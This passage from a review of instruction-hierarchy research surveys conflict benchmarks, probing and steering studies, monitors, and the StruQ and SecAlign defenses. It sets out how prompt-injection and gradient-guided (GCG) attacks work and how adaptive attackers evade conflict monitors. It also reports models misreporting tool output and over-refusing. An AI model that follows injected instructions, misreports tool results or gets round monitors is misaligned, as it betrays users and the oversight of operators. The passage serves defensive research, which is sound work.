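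A model passes a conflict if it follows the higher-ranked requirement. It doesn't have to finish the user's task unless the requirement demands that. A refusal therefore passes when the requirement is a prohibition and fails when it calls for specific content or actions. An empty answer always fails. Programs do most of the checking, and a language model helps in 1,103 scenarios. The language model's judgments matched human labels on all 300 answers in a sample.

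The averaging gives each category equal weight, whatever its size. Each set of conflicts, or track, covers six of the seven categories. If $F_c$ is the set of families in category $c$, and $p_f$ is the share of scenarios that the model passes in family $f$, the score for a track is

$$T = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c=1}^{6}\frac{1}{|F_c|}\sum_{f \in F_c} p_f$$

and the overall score is the average of the two tracks. This keeps large families from dominating. Format tests make up 576 of the 1,824 tool conflicts, or 32%, but count for only a sixth of the tool score. A single scenario about leaking other customers' support tickets carries 12 times as much weight as one about appending an emoji. Models did worst on format, so a plain average over the tool scenarios would have been several points lower.

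### Scores of 32 model configurations

McCauley and colleagues ran every scenario five times on 32 configurations, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% for Qwen 3 235B to 97.8% for GPT 5.4 with medium reasoning. The average was 84.6% when the user contradicted the system message and 69.6% when tool output contained text meant to redirect the model. The table shows selected results, with each conflict score followed by its control score.

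| Model | System over user: conflict / control | User over tool: conflict / control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, medium reasoning | 98.3 / 99.5 | 97.2 / 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.5 / 99.0 | 97.0 / 99.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 / 98.4 | 100.0 / 99.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning | 95.6 / 98.9 | 93.0 / 99.7 |
| GPT 5.4, no reasoning | 94.0 / 99.2 | 81.2 / 99.7 |
| Grok 4.20, reasoning | 92.7 / 97.4 | 61.2 / 97.6 |
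| GPT-4o | 85.7 / 97.2 | 61.7 / 98.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 / 86.8 | 33.7 / 91.5 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 / 94.8 | 5.4 / 97.9 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6 / 96.6 | 69.6 / 98.3 |

Closed models averaged 88.7% on system-user conflicts and 79.3% on tool conflicts. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights, averaged 78.6% and 55.5%. The open-weight Gemma 4 31B beat most of the closed models, so having open weights doesn't in itself prevent a model from scoring well.

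Models that scored well on one track did not always score well on the other. Grok 4.20 with reasoning scored more than 30 points lower on tool conflicts than on system-user conflicts. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the reverse pattern, passing every tool conflict in all five runs but following only 81.6% of the system's restrictions on which tools it could use.

Averages within a track also hide large differences. Models kept format rules in 84.5% of cases when a user contradicted the system message, but resisted unrequested format changes from a tool's output in only 49.8%. They closed other people's support tickets in just 6% of the tests designed to make them do so, but misreported what a tool had returned in more than half of the tests with instructions to do so.

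Restrictions on tools followed a different pattern. In the system-user conflicts, models obeyed a ban on one named tool 89.5% of the time, a ban on all tools but one 70.4% of the time, and a ban on every tool 53.2% of the time. A ban on every tool is the simplest to state, so models probably understand it. Perhaps training rewards them so heavily for using tools that they ignore the ban when a request seems to need one.

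The results for tool output suggest that many models respond to both the content and the source of an injected instruction. A model that ranked text purely by source would ignore a request to write in capital letters as reliably as a request to close someone's tickets. Developers have good reason to train models hard against leaks and unauthorized actions, and McCauley and colleagues acknowledge that such training may overlap with their tests.

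The low format scores may also partly reflect how the benchmark defines a failure. If a user asks for a summary and doesn't mention capital letters, a note in the source text asking for capitals doesn't contradict the request. The model should therefore follow the note under Guo and colleagues' formula, but not under OpenAI's Model Spec, whose position the benchmark shares. Misreporting a tool's output is a failure under both, since anyone who asks for a summary wants an accurate one.

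Reasoning helped considerably on the same format tests. GPT 5.4 resisted 43.3% of the injected format changes with no reasoning, 74.1% with a little and 87.6% with a medium amount. An operator who turns reasoning down to save money may lose much of this robustness.

These scores will soon be out of date. The newest models in the study are GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the model the researchers used as a judge, GPT 5.6 Terra, is newer than any OpenAI model they tested. The study includes no Gemini models.

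### Why stricter wording helps, and when it appears not to

Each system-user rule in the benchmark has versions at up to three levels of strictness. The first states the rule. The second closes some loopholes and tells the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. Across the 99 scenarios that appear at all three levels, average compliance rose from 78.3% at the first level to 93.2% at the second. Qwen 3 235B rose from 33.1% to 70.6%.

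The simplest explanation is that a bare rule leaves unclear whether the user may change it, and the second level removes that ambiguity. The same ambiguity complicates *Control Illusion*.

Average compliance dropped to 85.0% at the third level, where the system message also prescribes a refusal. To pass, a model must both keep the rule and give that refusal, so a model that politely declines in its own words fails. The drop therefore does not show that stricter wording backfired. DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1%, but the published scores don't separate cases where it broke the original rule from cases where it only refused without giving the prescribed refusal.

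The three levels of the tool track give the model no warning about tool output, a brief warning or a detailed one. None requires extra refusal, and average compliance rose from 63.4% to 69.3% to 76.2%. The benefit of the warnings varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 with reasoning and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite both started at about 31%, but the detailed warning raised Grok to 88.9% and Nova to only 35.2%.

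This seems inconsistent with IHEval, where a reminder of the ranking made little difference, but the two benchmarks used different reminders. IHEval stated a general order of priority, while IH-Benchmark's stricter messages address the specific rule or danger. IH-Benchmark also tested newer models, and nobody has tested both kinds of reminder on the same models.

### Refusals and ordinary mistakes

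The controls in IH-Benchmark mostly rule out inability as an explanation for low scores. Models passed 96.6% of controls on the system-user track and 98.3% on the tool track. If ordinary mistakes were equally common in the conflict tests, they would account for about 3 of the 15 points that models lost on system-user conflicts and 2 of the 30 that they lost on tool conflicts. Inability can't explain Qwen 3 235B's low score on tool conflicts, because it passed 97.9% of the tool controls but 5.4% of the conflicts. The result for DeepSeek V3.1 is less clear because it failed 13% of the system-user controls.

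A model can also score too high by refusing so often that it rarely breaks a prohibition. To check for this, the researchers took 10,000 passes from the tool track and judged whether the model had also done what the user asked. It had fully completed the task in 79.0% of them, substantially completed it in 16.8%, and not attempted it in only about 1%. High scores on tool conflicts therefore don't come mainly from refusing. The check excluded two families whose task was an action rather than an answer.

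McCauley and colleagues report no similar check for the system-user track, where refusal is often the correct response and is required at the strictest level. The controls show that models seldom refuse requests that are plainly compatible with the system message, but not how models handle borderline requests, such as the harmless questions resembling attacks that Wallace and colleagues used to expose over-refusal.

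GPT-4o scored 49.5 on IHEval's single-turn formatting conflicts and 79.9 on IH-Benchmark's system-user format tests. Differences in how the benchmarks score refusals may partly explain the gap. A model passes in IH-Benchmark if it declines to say a forbidden word, whereas IHEval gives credit only for completing the main instruction. IH-Benchmark also includes more strictly worded system messages, and the two studies may have used different versions of GPT-4o.

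### What a perfect score on fixed conflicts can show

Claude Opus 4.6 scored an impressive 100% on tool conflicts, but the test is a fixed set of 1,824 known cases, and most of the injected instructions would be harmless in another context. The model handles these cases reliably, but the score doesn't measure how it would perform against an adaptive attack.

The benchmark presents injected instructions in four ways, from a plain addition to the tool's text to more elaborate versions designed to pull the model away from its task. Average compliance was 75.4% with the plain version and 64.0% with the most elaborate. Nova 2 Lite fell from 46.2% to 12.4%, but Grok 4.20 with reasoning rose from 50.6% to 77.2%. Even with only four attempts, an attacker who adapted by keeping whichever version worked best on a particular model would succeed more often than the average score implies.

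The three researchers work for HiddenLayer, an AI security company with a commercial interest in evidence that models are vulnerable. Several models scored nearly perfectly, which suggests that the researchers did not simply design the tests to make every model look bad. Independent replication would be a better check for bias, and the researchers say they will link to their scenarios and code after peer review.

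### Up to 12 levels of priority

Three or four roles may be too few for an agent that takes instructions from a system message, a configuration file, stored notes and several users. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind IHEval, tested whether models can apply a longer ranking given in the prompt in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*. In their ManyIH-Bench, each conflicting instruction has a number, and the one with the lowest number takes priority. All the conflicting instructions are in the same message, so roles don't affect which one the model should follow.

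The benchmark has 853 tasks. In 427 of them, the model writes a short program while obeying style rules that clash, for example over whether to indent with tabs or spaces. The other 426 tasks adapt instructions written for 46 real agents. None of the instructions is disguised or hostile. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 42.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored 39.5%.

A single broken rule fails the whole task, so those scores are lower than the rate at which models follow individual rules. GPT-5.4 obeyed every winning style rule in 67.9% of the programming tasks, which have an average of six such rules each. If it handled the rules independently, following each one about 94% of the time would produce roughly that score, since $0.94^6 \approx 0.69$. The whole-task score is still the relevant one for an agent that must obey all of its instructions.

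Better evidence that models struggle to rank instructions comes from an experiment that kept the number of rules they should follow the same while adding lower-ranked ones. When the programming tasks went from six levels with no conflicts to 12 levels with up to 11 conflicts, every model's overall score fell, by between 6.8 points for a small Qwen model and 24.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts also got longer, which may account for part of the decline.

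Models were sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each performed about 8 points worse when the ranks were replaced with arbitrary scores, where the highest wins. Changing those scores slightly without changing their order reversed the outcome in 16.4% of GPT-5.4's programming tasks, although some of these reversals could be ordinary variation between runs.

Zhang and colleagues contrast the low scores with the more than 99% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 on conflicts between two levels. The comparison proves little because the models, tasks and scoring all differ. The study is better evidence about whether models can reason through an explicit ranking than about whether training has taught them to respect roles.

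### Conflicts in several languages

Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026), in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 13 models with the competing instructions in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi or Chinese. Their conflicts concern output format, translation against question answering, a password check and the persona that the model should adopt. To separate ranking from general ability in each language, they divide the score under conflict by the score that the same model gets when only the higher-ranked instruction is present:

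$$\text{HCR} = \frac{\text{score with the conflict}}{\text{score without it}}$$

The hierarchy compliance rate is a model's score with a conflict divided by its score without one. A model that scores 45% with a conflict and 90% without one has a rate of 50%, and so does a model that scores 20% and 40%. The ratio makes languages easier to compare, but it doesn't show how often the model fails at the task without a conflict.

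Language had a moderate effect on compliance, which averaged 3.0 points higher when the two instructions were in different languages. The contrast may help the model tell them apart. English instructions were hard to override in either position. When a system message conflicted with a tool's output, compliance averaged 65.6% with the system message in English and the tool's output in Hindi, but 51.1% with the languages swapped. An operator who tests only in English may therefore overestimate how well a Hindi system message will hold.

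Differences between models were much larger. GPT-5 stayed above 95% whatever languages the higher- and lower-ranked instructions were in, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 61% and Qwen3 30B about 21%.

Moon and colleagues also found that models followed system messages least often when they conflicted with user instructions. On average, models followed the higher-ranked instruction 45.2% of the time for system over user, 56.1% for system over tool and 60.9% for user over tool. In IH-Benchmark, tool conflicts were harder. Moon and colleagues tested more small open-weight models, and their tool conflicts directly contradict the user's instruction, while those in IH-Benchmark add something nobody requested. The choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 is in both studies. It averaged about 61% in Moon and colleagues' study and 90.9% in IH-Benchmark.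 Even with the higher-ranked instruction in English, its rate in Moon and colleagues' study was only 71%.

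## Studies of where in the model the priority is lost

Conflict benchmarks measure which instruction a model followed, but not why. A model that breaks a system rule may have failed to detect that the user contradicted it, detected the contradiction without tracking which instruction ranks higher, or identified the higher-ranked instruction but not followed it. Each explanation needs a different fix, so several teams have looked for evidence inside the models or in the reasoning that some models write before they answer.

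### Probing and steering

As a model processes a prompt, each layer turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from these activations, such as whether the model is about to follow the system or the user. Most probes are linear: they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. If a probe predicts well on new prompts, the activations contain information about what it was trained to predict.

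The model may not use the information a probe finds. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes this as a main limitation of the method. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, for example, that activations may hold leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never read. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports experiments in which removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed the model's output much more often than removing features that mattered only to the probe.

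Steering is a test of cause. Researchers choose a direction $v$, often taken from a probe, and add some multiple of it to the activations $h$ while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If the model follows the system instruction more often as $\alpha$ grows, the direction affects its choice. Too large an $\alpha$ makes the model produce gibberish, so researchers also have to check that the answers still make sense.

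### How much weight the system role carries

A model may follow a rule in the system message because of where the rule appears, or because it would have followed that rule over the opposing one anyway. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two explanations. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible rules on matters such as language, format and tone, and tested eight models on 50 tasks. They gave each model one rule alone in the system message, one rule alone in the user message, opposing rules in the two messages, and both rules in the user message.

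Every model followed a lone rule at least 94% of the time. When the two messages conflicted, obedience to the system's rule ranged from 10 to 96%. To isolate the effect of the role, the researchers defined a System Authority Delta:

$$\text{SAD} = \text{SCR} - D_{\text{first}}$$

SCR is the system compliance rate when the two messages conflict, and $D_{\text{first}}$ is the rate at which the model follows the first-listed rule when both rules are in the user message. If the model follows that rule 50% of the time, and moving it to the system message raises the rate to 70%, the delta (SCR − $D_{\text{first}}$) is +0.20. A drop to 30% would give a delta of −0.20, meaning the model followed the rule more often when it was in the user message.

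| Group | Model | System Authority Delta |
|---|---|---|
| Respects the hierarchy | Gemma 4 31B | +0.45 |
| | gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| | Gemma 4 E4B | +0.19 |
| No clear effect | Gemma 3 27B | +0.02 |
| | Gemma 4 E2B | −0.03 |
| Goes against the hierarchy | Qwen2.5 7B | −0.15 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.26 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.29 |

Gemma 3's result is unsurprising because its prompt format has no system role and puts the system's text in the user's turn. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts, about the same as its average in *Control Illusion*. Stronger wording in the system message had almost no effect on Llama's compliance but raised gpt-oss-20b's by 27 points.

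A negative delta doesn't prove that a model gives the system role less weight, because the comparison also changes whether the two rules share a message. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) measured the effect of sharing a message separately in 14 open-weight models. When two conflicting lines shared a user message, the models followed the first 72 to 95% of the time. When the lines were in two separate user messages, the models followed the first 23 to 63% of the time. A drop of this size could produce Llama's whole delta even if the system role had no effect, although the study didn't include Llama.

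Laddha and colleagues also found that, on tasks about choosing a tool or writing a file, models followed an operator's policy less often when it was in the system or developer message than when the same text came first in a user message. Every model they tested showed this gap, which ranged from 6 to 49 points and can't be explained by the message boundary.

### What the activations of Llama 3.1 8B reveal

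Balp-Straffon and colleagues then probed Llama 3.1 8B just before it began to answer. They kept only answers that followed one of the two rules and balanced the outcomes, so that guessing would score 0.50. Their best probe scored 0.97.

That score should be compared with a baseline, because some rules are much easier to override than others. A classifier given only which rules were in the prompt, how they were phrased and which was in the system message scored 0.80. The best probe therefore detected information beyond these surface features, but the weakest of the three kinds of probe, at 0.81, detected little more. Qwen2.5 7B and gpt-oss-20b gave similar results, with best scores of 0.95 and 0.93, so probes can read the outcome both in a model that tends to respect the hierarchy and in models that don't.

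The probe predicts which instruction will win, not which one should, so it doesn't really show that Llama represents the ranking and fails to act on it. As the researchers acknowledge, a model that sometimes follows one side and sometimes the other must encode the difference somewhere. The signal also seems to depend on the kind of rule. When they trained probes on one category of rule and tested them on another, accuracy averaged 0.50 for Qwen and 0.56 for gpt-oss, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 within a category. A general signal that the system instruction should win ought to have transferred better.

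The steering experiment is stronger evidence. The researchers trained a separate probe on each of four pairs of rules, averaged the four directions and added the result at layer 12. The share of coherent answers that obeyed the system's rule rose from 13.2% to 53.0%. The direction that best separated the outcomes raised it to only 15.6%, so a good probe doesn't necessarily make a good steering direction.

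The results behind the average were uneven. For list style and opening word, steering worked whichever rule was in the system message. For JSON against plain text, it worked when the system message asked for plain text and hardly at all when it asked for JSON. Pushing the model toward plain text, regardless of who requested it, would produce the same pattern. Verb tense showed a similar asymmetry, but the program that checked the answers sometimes mistook the future tense for the present. Only half of the pairs therefore give clear evidence of a direction that favors the system message regardless of what it asks for.

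This problem is clearer in *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025), an earlier study of the same Llama model. Zeng expanded the *Control Illusion* conflicts to 120,000 prompts and trained probes to predict whether the model would follow the higher-ranked rule, the lower-ranked one or neither. The probes' performance rose quickly through the early layers and leveled off around layer 10, which Zeng takes as a sign that the model decides early. But the study has no baseline that uses only surface features, so the probes' early success may partly reflect which rules were in the prompt.

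Zeng also found that probes for system-user conflicts pointed in almost unrelated directions to those for social conflicts, such as a majority against a minority, and concluded that the model handles the two kinds separately. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that different methods produced nearly unrelated directions even for the same conflicts in the same model.

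Zeng measured how much the text of each rule raised or lowered the score of the first word of the model's response. In 25.6% of system-user prompts, one rule raised the score and the other lowered it. (The workshop abstract of *Who is In Charge?* gives 17%.) The share was lower for majority against minority, at 16.4%. However, the favored rule had at least as much influence as its rival in 71.0% of all prompts, compared with 6.5% for the system's rule. Zeng calls these opposite effects "conflict detection", which overstates the result, because two rules can affect a word's score in opposite directions without anything in the model detecting that they are incompatible.

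Zeng then tried to transfer the social effect by steering system-user conflicts toward the average activations of majority-minority conflicts. This changed the answers but did not make them favor the system. In a conflict over the word "like", for example, steering made the model use the word more often, whether the system or the user had asked for it. Even steering in a random direction had some effect.

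### Adjusting the influence of each message

V-Steer, a steering method from July 2026, gets much larger gains by using the location of the privileged text. Zeng and colleagues look for attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, in which the user's rule affects the first word of the answer more than the system's rule does. In those heads, they amplify the stored values for the system's rule and shrink those for the user's. On simple *Control Illusion* prompts, this raised the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B obeyed the system's rule from 6.8% to 83.5%.

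The researchers supply the ranking themselves, so this doesn't show that the model represents which rule should have more influence. When they reversed the method on social conflicts, weakening the CEO's rule and strengthening the intern's, obedience to the CEO fell from 42.1% to 14.9%. The method also doesn't trace the failure to particular heads, since editing every head raised obedience to 83.9%, slightly more than editing only the selected ones. Editing every head did, however, produce more degenerate, repetitive answers (0.29% against 0.02%).

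Emphasizing the rule, as *Control Illusion* did, barely changed the pattern of attention heads favoring the user, which helps explain why the emphasis had so little effect.

On the broader IHEval benchmark, V-Steer raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score under conflict from 11.4 to 38.3. But a simpler version that weakens the entire user message lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 66.1 to 57.6. With a gentler setting, the MMLU score was 64.2 and obedience still rose to 60.6%.

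### Position and task type as substitutes for role

A model may pass a role test without using roles. In most tests, the system message comes first and contains the main task, so a model could score well by following the earliest text or whatever looks most like a task. Researchers call this shortcut learning because the model learns a cue that happens to coincide with the right answer.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, first looked for shortcuts in a GPT-3.5 model they had trained on data based on Wallace and colleagues' method. They gave it a system message with restrictions and added a sentence telling it to ignore them, either in the user message or in the system message. The trained model refused the restricted request 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user message and 99.2% when it was in the system message. Before training, the rates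 were 100% and 74%, so training had made the model less sensitive to where the sentence came from. The model had apparently learned to refuse in response to the sentence's wording, which would also explain how Wallace and colleagues' model resisted jailbreaks placed in the system message.

Refusing isn't clearly wrong when a system message contradicts itself, so the team also ran a cleaner experiment. They trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the system message set a task and the user message could be read either as material for that task or as a new instruction. The correct answer always treated the user message as material. The training data contained no attacks, so the model couldn't succeed by memorizing what attacks look like.

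Training raised the share of attacks the model resisted from 10% to 90% on one Gandalf test, but only from 4% to 33% on two sets from Tensor Trust. The researchers then swapped the contents of the system and user messages, and the model's answers hardly changed. The model had learned which kinds of task to carry out, whichever message they appeared in. Adding swapped examples to the training raised the two Tensor Trust results to 96% and 72%.

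The improved model had another shortcut, which was to give priority to the earliest text rather than to everything in the system message. Placing a few generic sentences before the main instruction in the system message cut its accuracy on one test from 100% to below 50%. Placing the same kind of text after the instruction did much less harm. To rule out the meaning of the added sentences as the cause, Wang and colleagues replaced them with blank filler, and then changed only the position numbers that mark where each token is. In both cases, the model failed more often as the instruction moved away from the beginning.

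Wang and colleagues based their proposed repair on this finding. They left a large gap between the position numbers of the system and user messages to mark each token's role more clearly. Without the swapped examples, resistance to Tensor Trust's extraction attacks rose from 33% to 62%, but resistance to its hijacking attacks rose only from 33% to 37%, and the Gandalf result fell from 90% to 85%.

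Style can override the role label too. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained probes on identical passages under different role labels, so the probes could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied the probes to ordinary conversations. The probes classified text that read like a user's message mostly as user text, even when it had a tool label. These models do represent who is speaking, but they infer it largely from the style of the text. Across 1,000 injection attempts on agents, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. This is only a correlation, but it links the probes' measurements to the models' behavior.

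### Failures in the written reasoning of larger models

Probing and steering require access to a model's weights, and most of these experiments used models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The internal causes of failure in the largest commercial models may be different. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, studied larger models by reading the reasoning they write before answering. They assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong:

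- identification, where the reasoning leaves out or misstates a relevant instruction
- resolution, where it includes the instructions but picks the wrong winner
- realization, where it picks the right winner and the answer breaks the rule anyway

Researchers took conflicts from IHEval and inserted up to eight harmless exchanges between the system's rule and the user's contradiction. Failures generally became more common as the conversation grew. On formatting rules, Qwen3.6 35B failed mostly by wrongly giving the user's instruction priority in short conversations and by overlooking the system's rule in long ones. On safety conflicts, such as attempts to extract a password, it still mainly gave the user's instruction priority, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed mostly at realization, meaning that it identified the right priority but didn't follow it in the answer. In one case, a model reasoned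 that it must not reveal a secret code, then included the code in its answer.

Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge that written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer. The model may have registered the rule even if its reasoning doesn't mention it. In addition, another language model did the sorting.

A model can recognize a conflict between instructions without resolving it correctly. In a separate test, Gemma 4 31B had to answer only in English while the user asked for French. Its compliance with the English-only instruction fell from 61.7% after one inserted exchange to zero after eight, yet it recognized the conflict almost perfectly when asked directly. Similarly, *Silent Arbitration* (2026) found that five smaller models given conflicting instructions of equal rank often recognized the incompatibility when asked but rarely mentioned it while doing the task.

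Kariyappa and Suh used this ability for two fixes that need no training. An input monitor, a second copy of the model, checks the conversation for conflicts while the first copy starts to answer. If the monitor finds one, the system adds a warning and restarts the answer. An output monitor reviews the finished draft and has the model rewrite it if necessary. The table gives the percentage of conflicts each monitor recognized, then the percentage of compatible requests it wrongly flagged.

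| Model | Conflict | Input monitor | Output monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Formatting rules | 99.6 / 0.2 | 97.6 / 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Formatting rules | 98.2 / 12.2 | 88.7 / 13.9 |
| GPT-5.3 | Formatting rules | 99.4 / 2.4 | 96.7 / 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Safety | 96.1 / 0.1 | 94.0 / 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Safety | 79.3 / 0.4 | 73.5 / 20.8 |
| GPT-5.3 | Safety | 93.0 / 0.1 | 90.9 / 0.0 |

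The output monitor worked best on formatting rules, removing 81 to 99% of failures depending on the model, though it made typical responses 48% slower. Its safety results were more mixed. Many of Claude's failures remained because the monitor accepted refusals that quoted the phrase the model was supposed to protect.

Both monitors did worse against an adaptive attacker, a model that could revise each attack up to eight times. The input monitor reduced successful attacks by 56% on Gemma, 45% on GPT-5.3, and less on Claude. It had flagged almost all of the attacks that still succeeded, but the model broke the rule despite the explicit warning. Better detection alone would not have stopped those flagged attacks.

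## Attacks optimized with access to the model's weights

The attackers that Kariyappa and Suh tested could only read a model's answers and revise their text. An attacker with the model's weights can also compute how changes to the text would affect the answer and search for text that works. OpenAI has not published its implementation of the instruction hierarchy, so researchers ran such attacks on StruQ and SecAlign, which have public code. Sizhe Chen of the University of California, Berkeley, led the work on both. The developers reported that SecAlign stopped nearly all optimized attacks. Three other teams then got far higher attack success rates, though their rates measure different things.

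### StruQ: separate channels for instructions and data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an old security flaw in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Engineers fixed that flaw by passing commands and data to the database separately. StruQ is designed to separate them for language models too, using delimiters, a filter and training.

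The delimiters are reserved tokens that mark where the instruction, the data and the response begin. Ordinary text that resembles a delimiter is encoded as different tokens. Before the data reaches the model, the filter removes copies of the real delimiters repeatedly until none are left, so an attacker can't forge the start of a new instruction.

The training teaches the model what the delimiters mean. Half of the examples are ordinary. In the other half, wherever an example has a data section, the researchers add a second instruction to it, sometimes after a fake answer that makes the original task look finished. On these examples, training minimizes the loss

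$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StruQ}} = -\log p(y_w \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the whole input (including the injected instruction), $y_w$ is the answer to the original instruction, and $p(y_w \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives that answer. The loss approaches zero as this probability approaches 1.

Chen and colleagues tested Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on 208 examples, usually with an injected instruction to print one particular word. Handwritten attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time on the defended models, compared with up to 96% on the undefended ones. The team also tried to get around its own filter with imitation delimiters, which worked at most 1% of the time. The defended models' ordinary answers were about as good as those of the undefended models.

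Optimized attacks succeeded much more often against StruQ. Injections written and refined by a second language model succeeded 9% of the time on Llama and 36% on Mistral. An attack that used the models' weights succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral. The StruQ paper presents the weight-based attack as a worst case and acknowledges that the defense is not yet fully secure.

### SecAlign: training against the wrong answer

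*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) attributed StruQ's remaining weakness to its loss, which depends only on the right answer. A language model has so many possible answers that training can make the right one more likely while hardly changing the probability of the one the attacker wants, unlike in a two-label classifier, where making one label more likely makes the other less likely.

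SecAlign therefore trains on preference pairs, using a standard method called direct preference optimization. For any answer $y$, let $\Delta(y)$ be the change in its log probability since this training began:

$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The loss compares this change for the two answers in a pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SecAlign}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

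As before, $x$ is the input with the injection, $y_w$ is the desired answer, and $y_l$ is the undesired answer, which responds to the injected instruction. The model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns an answer the probability $\pi_\theta$, and a frozen copy from before this training assigns it $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The constant $\beta$ sets how much a change in these probabilities matters, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

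At the start of training, the model and its copy are identical, so $\Delta$ is zero for both answers and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Suppose training leaves the desired answer as likely as before but makes the undesired one about 22,000 times less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value the researchers used, the expression in parentheses is then about 1 and the loss falls to about 0.31, whereas StruQ's loss stays the same.

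The training pairs require no human judgments. The injected instruction comes from another training example, and that example's normal answer serves as $y_l$.

Chen and colleagues tested SecAlign on five models, using the same 208 examples and a request for one fixed word. None of the main handwritten attacks succeeded. The table gives success rates, in percent, for two kinds of optimized attack. One uses the target model's gradients to search for effective text, and the other trains a language model to write it. Each cell lists the rates for the undefended model, StruQ and SecAlign, in that order.

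| Model | Gradient-guided search | Trained attacker model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 84 / 4 / 0 | 97 / 45 / 8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 89 / 15 / 1 | 81 / 27 / 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98 / 43 / 9 | 95 / 18 / 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 / 41 / 1 | 72 / 7 / 0 |
| Llama 7B | 97 / 60 / 14 | 60 / 4 / 1 |

The paper's abstract claims attack success rates below 10%, which holds for every model except Llama 7B. It also concludes that SecAlign "generalizes well against unknown and yet-to-come attacks". The training examples contained only simple injections, so the low rates for optimized attacks do show some generalization. But the claim about future attacks goes beyond the evidence, and the paper's discussion warns that untested attacks may evade SecAlign and recommends using it alongside other defenses.

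### How a gradient-guided search works

A gradient shows how a small change in each of many numbers would affect a result. Training uses gradients to adjust a model's weights so that it gives the right output. A gradient-guided attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input until the model gives the attacker's output. If $s$ is the text that the attacker can change, $x$ is the rest of the prompt, and $y_1, \ldots, y_m$ are the tokens of the desired output, the attacker tries to minimize

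$$\ell(s) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(y_j \mid x, s, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})$$

Each term is small when the model is likely to produce the next token the attacker wants. If the total is near zero, the model will almost certainly write the whole output.

Unlike weights, which can change by tiny amounts, tokens can only be replaced by other tokens. The most common algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), therefore uses the gradient to guess which replacements might lower the loss. It tries some of them, keeps the one with the lowest loss and repeats. The result is usually gibberish next to a readable injected instruction.

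An unsuccessful search doesn't prove that the model is robust. There are $10^{125}$ possible sequences of 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, and the algorithm examines a tiny fraction of them. It can also get stuck where no single replacement lowers the loss, even if changing several tokens would. SecAlign's results show how much the choice of search matters. Against StruQ on Llama 3 8B Instruct, the gradient-guided search succeeded 4% of the time and the trained attacker model 45%, so a developer who had run only the gradient-guided search would have thought the model nearly immune.

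In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) tested how much the gradient helps GCG. They ran GCG on 50 examples alongside a version that chose candidate replacements at random. Both started from the same text and tried the same number of candidates. Individual runs differed considerably, but the average difference in the lowest loss each method reached was close to zero. If the gradient gives so little guidance, GCG's failures against SecAlign are weak evidence that no effective attack text exists.

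### Three re-tests of the same defenses

Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, objected that the original evaluations relied mainly on a single injected instruction. They downloaded the defended versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct and injected a variety of complete tasks. For these models, the SecAlign paper reports GCG success rates of 4% with StruQ and 0% with SecAlign. OpenPromptInjection, one of their two benchmarks, has seven kinds of language task, including spam detection and summarizing. The other, MMLU-PI, consists of multiple-choice questions. Because the GCG search is slow, they ran it on only 50 OpenPromptInjection cases and 25 MMLU-PI cases.

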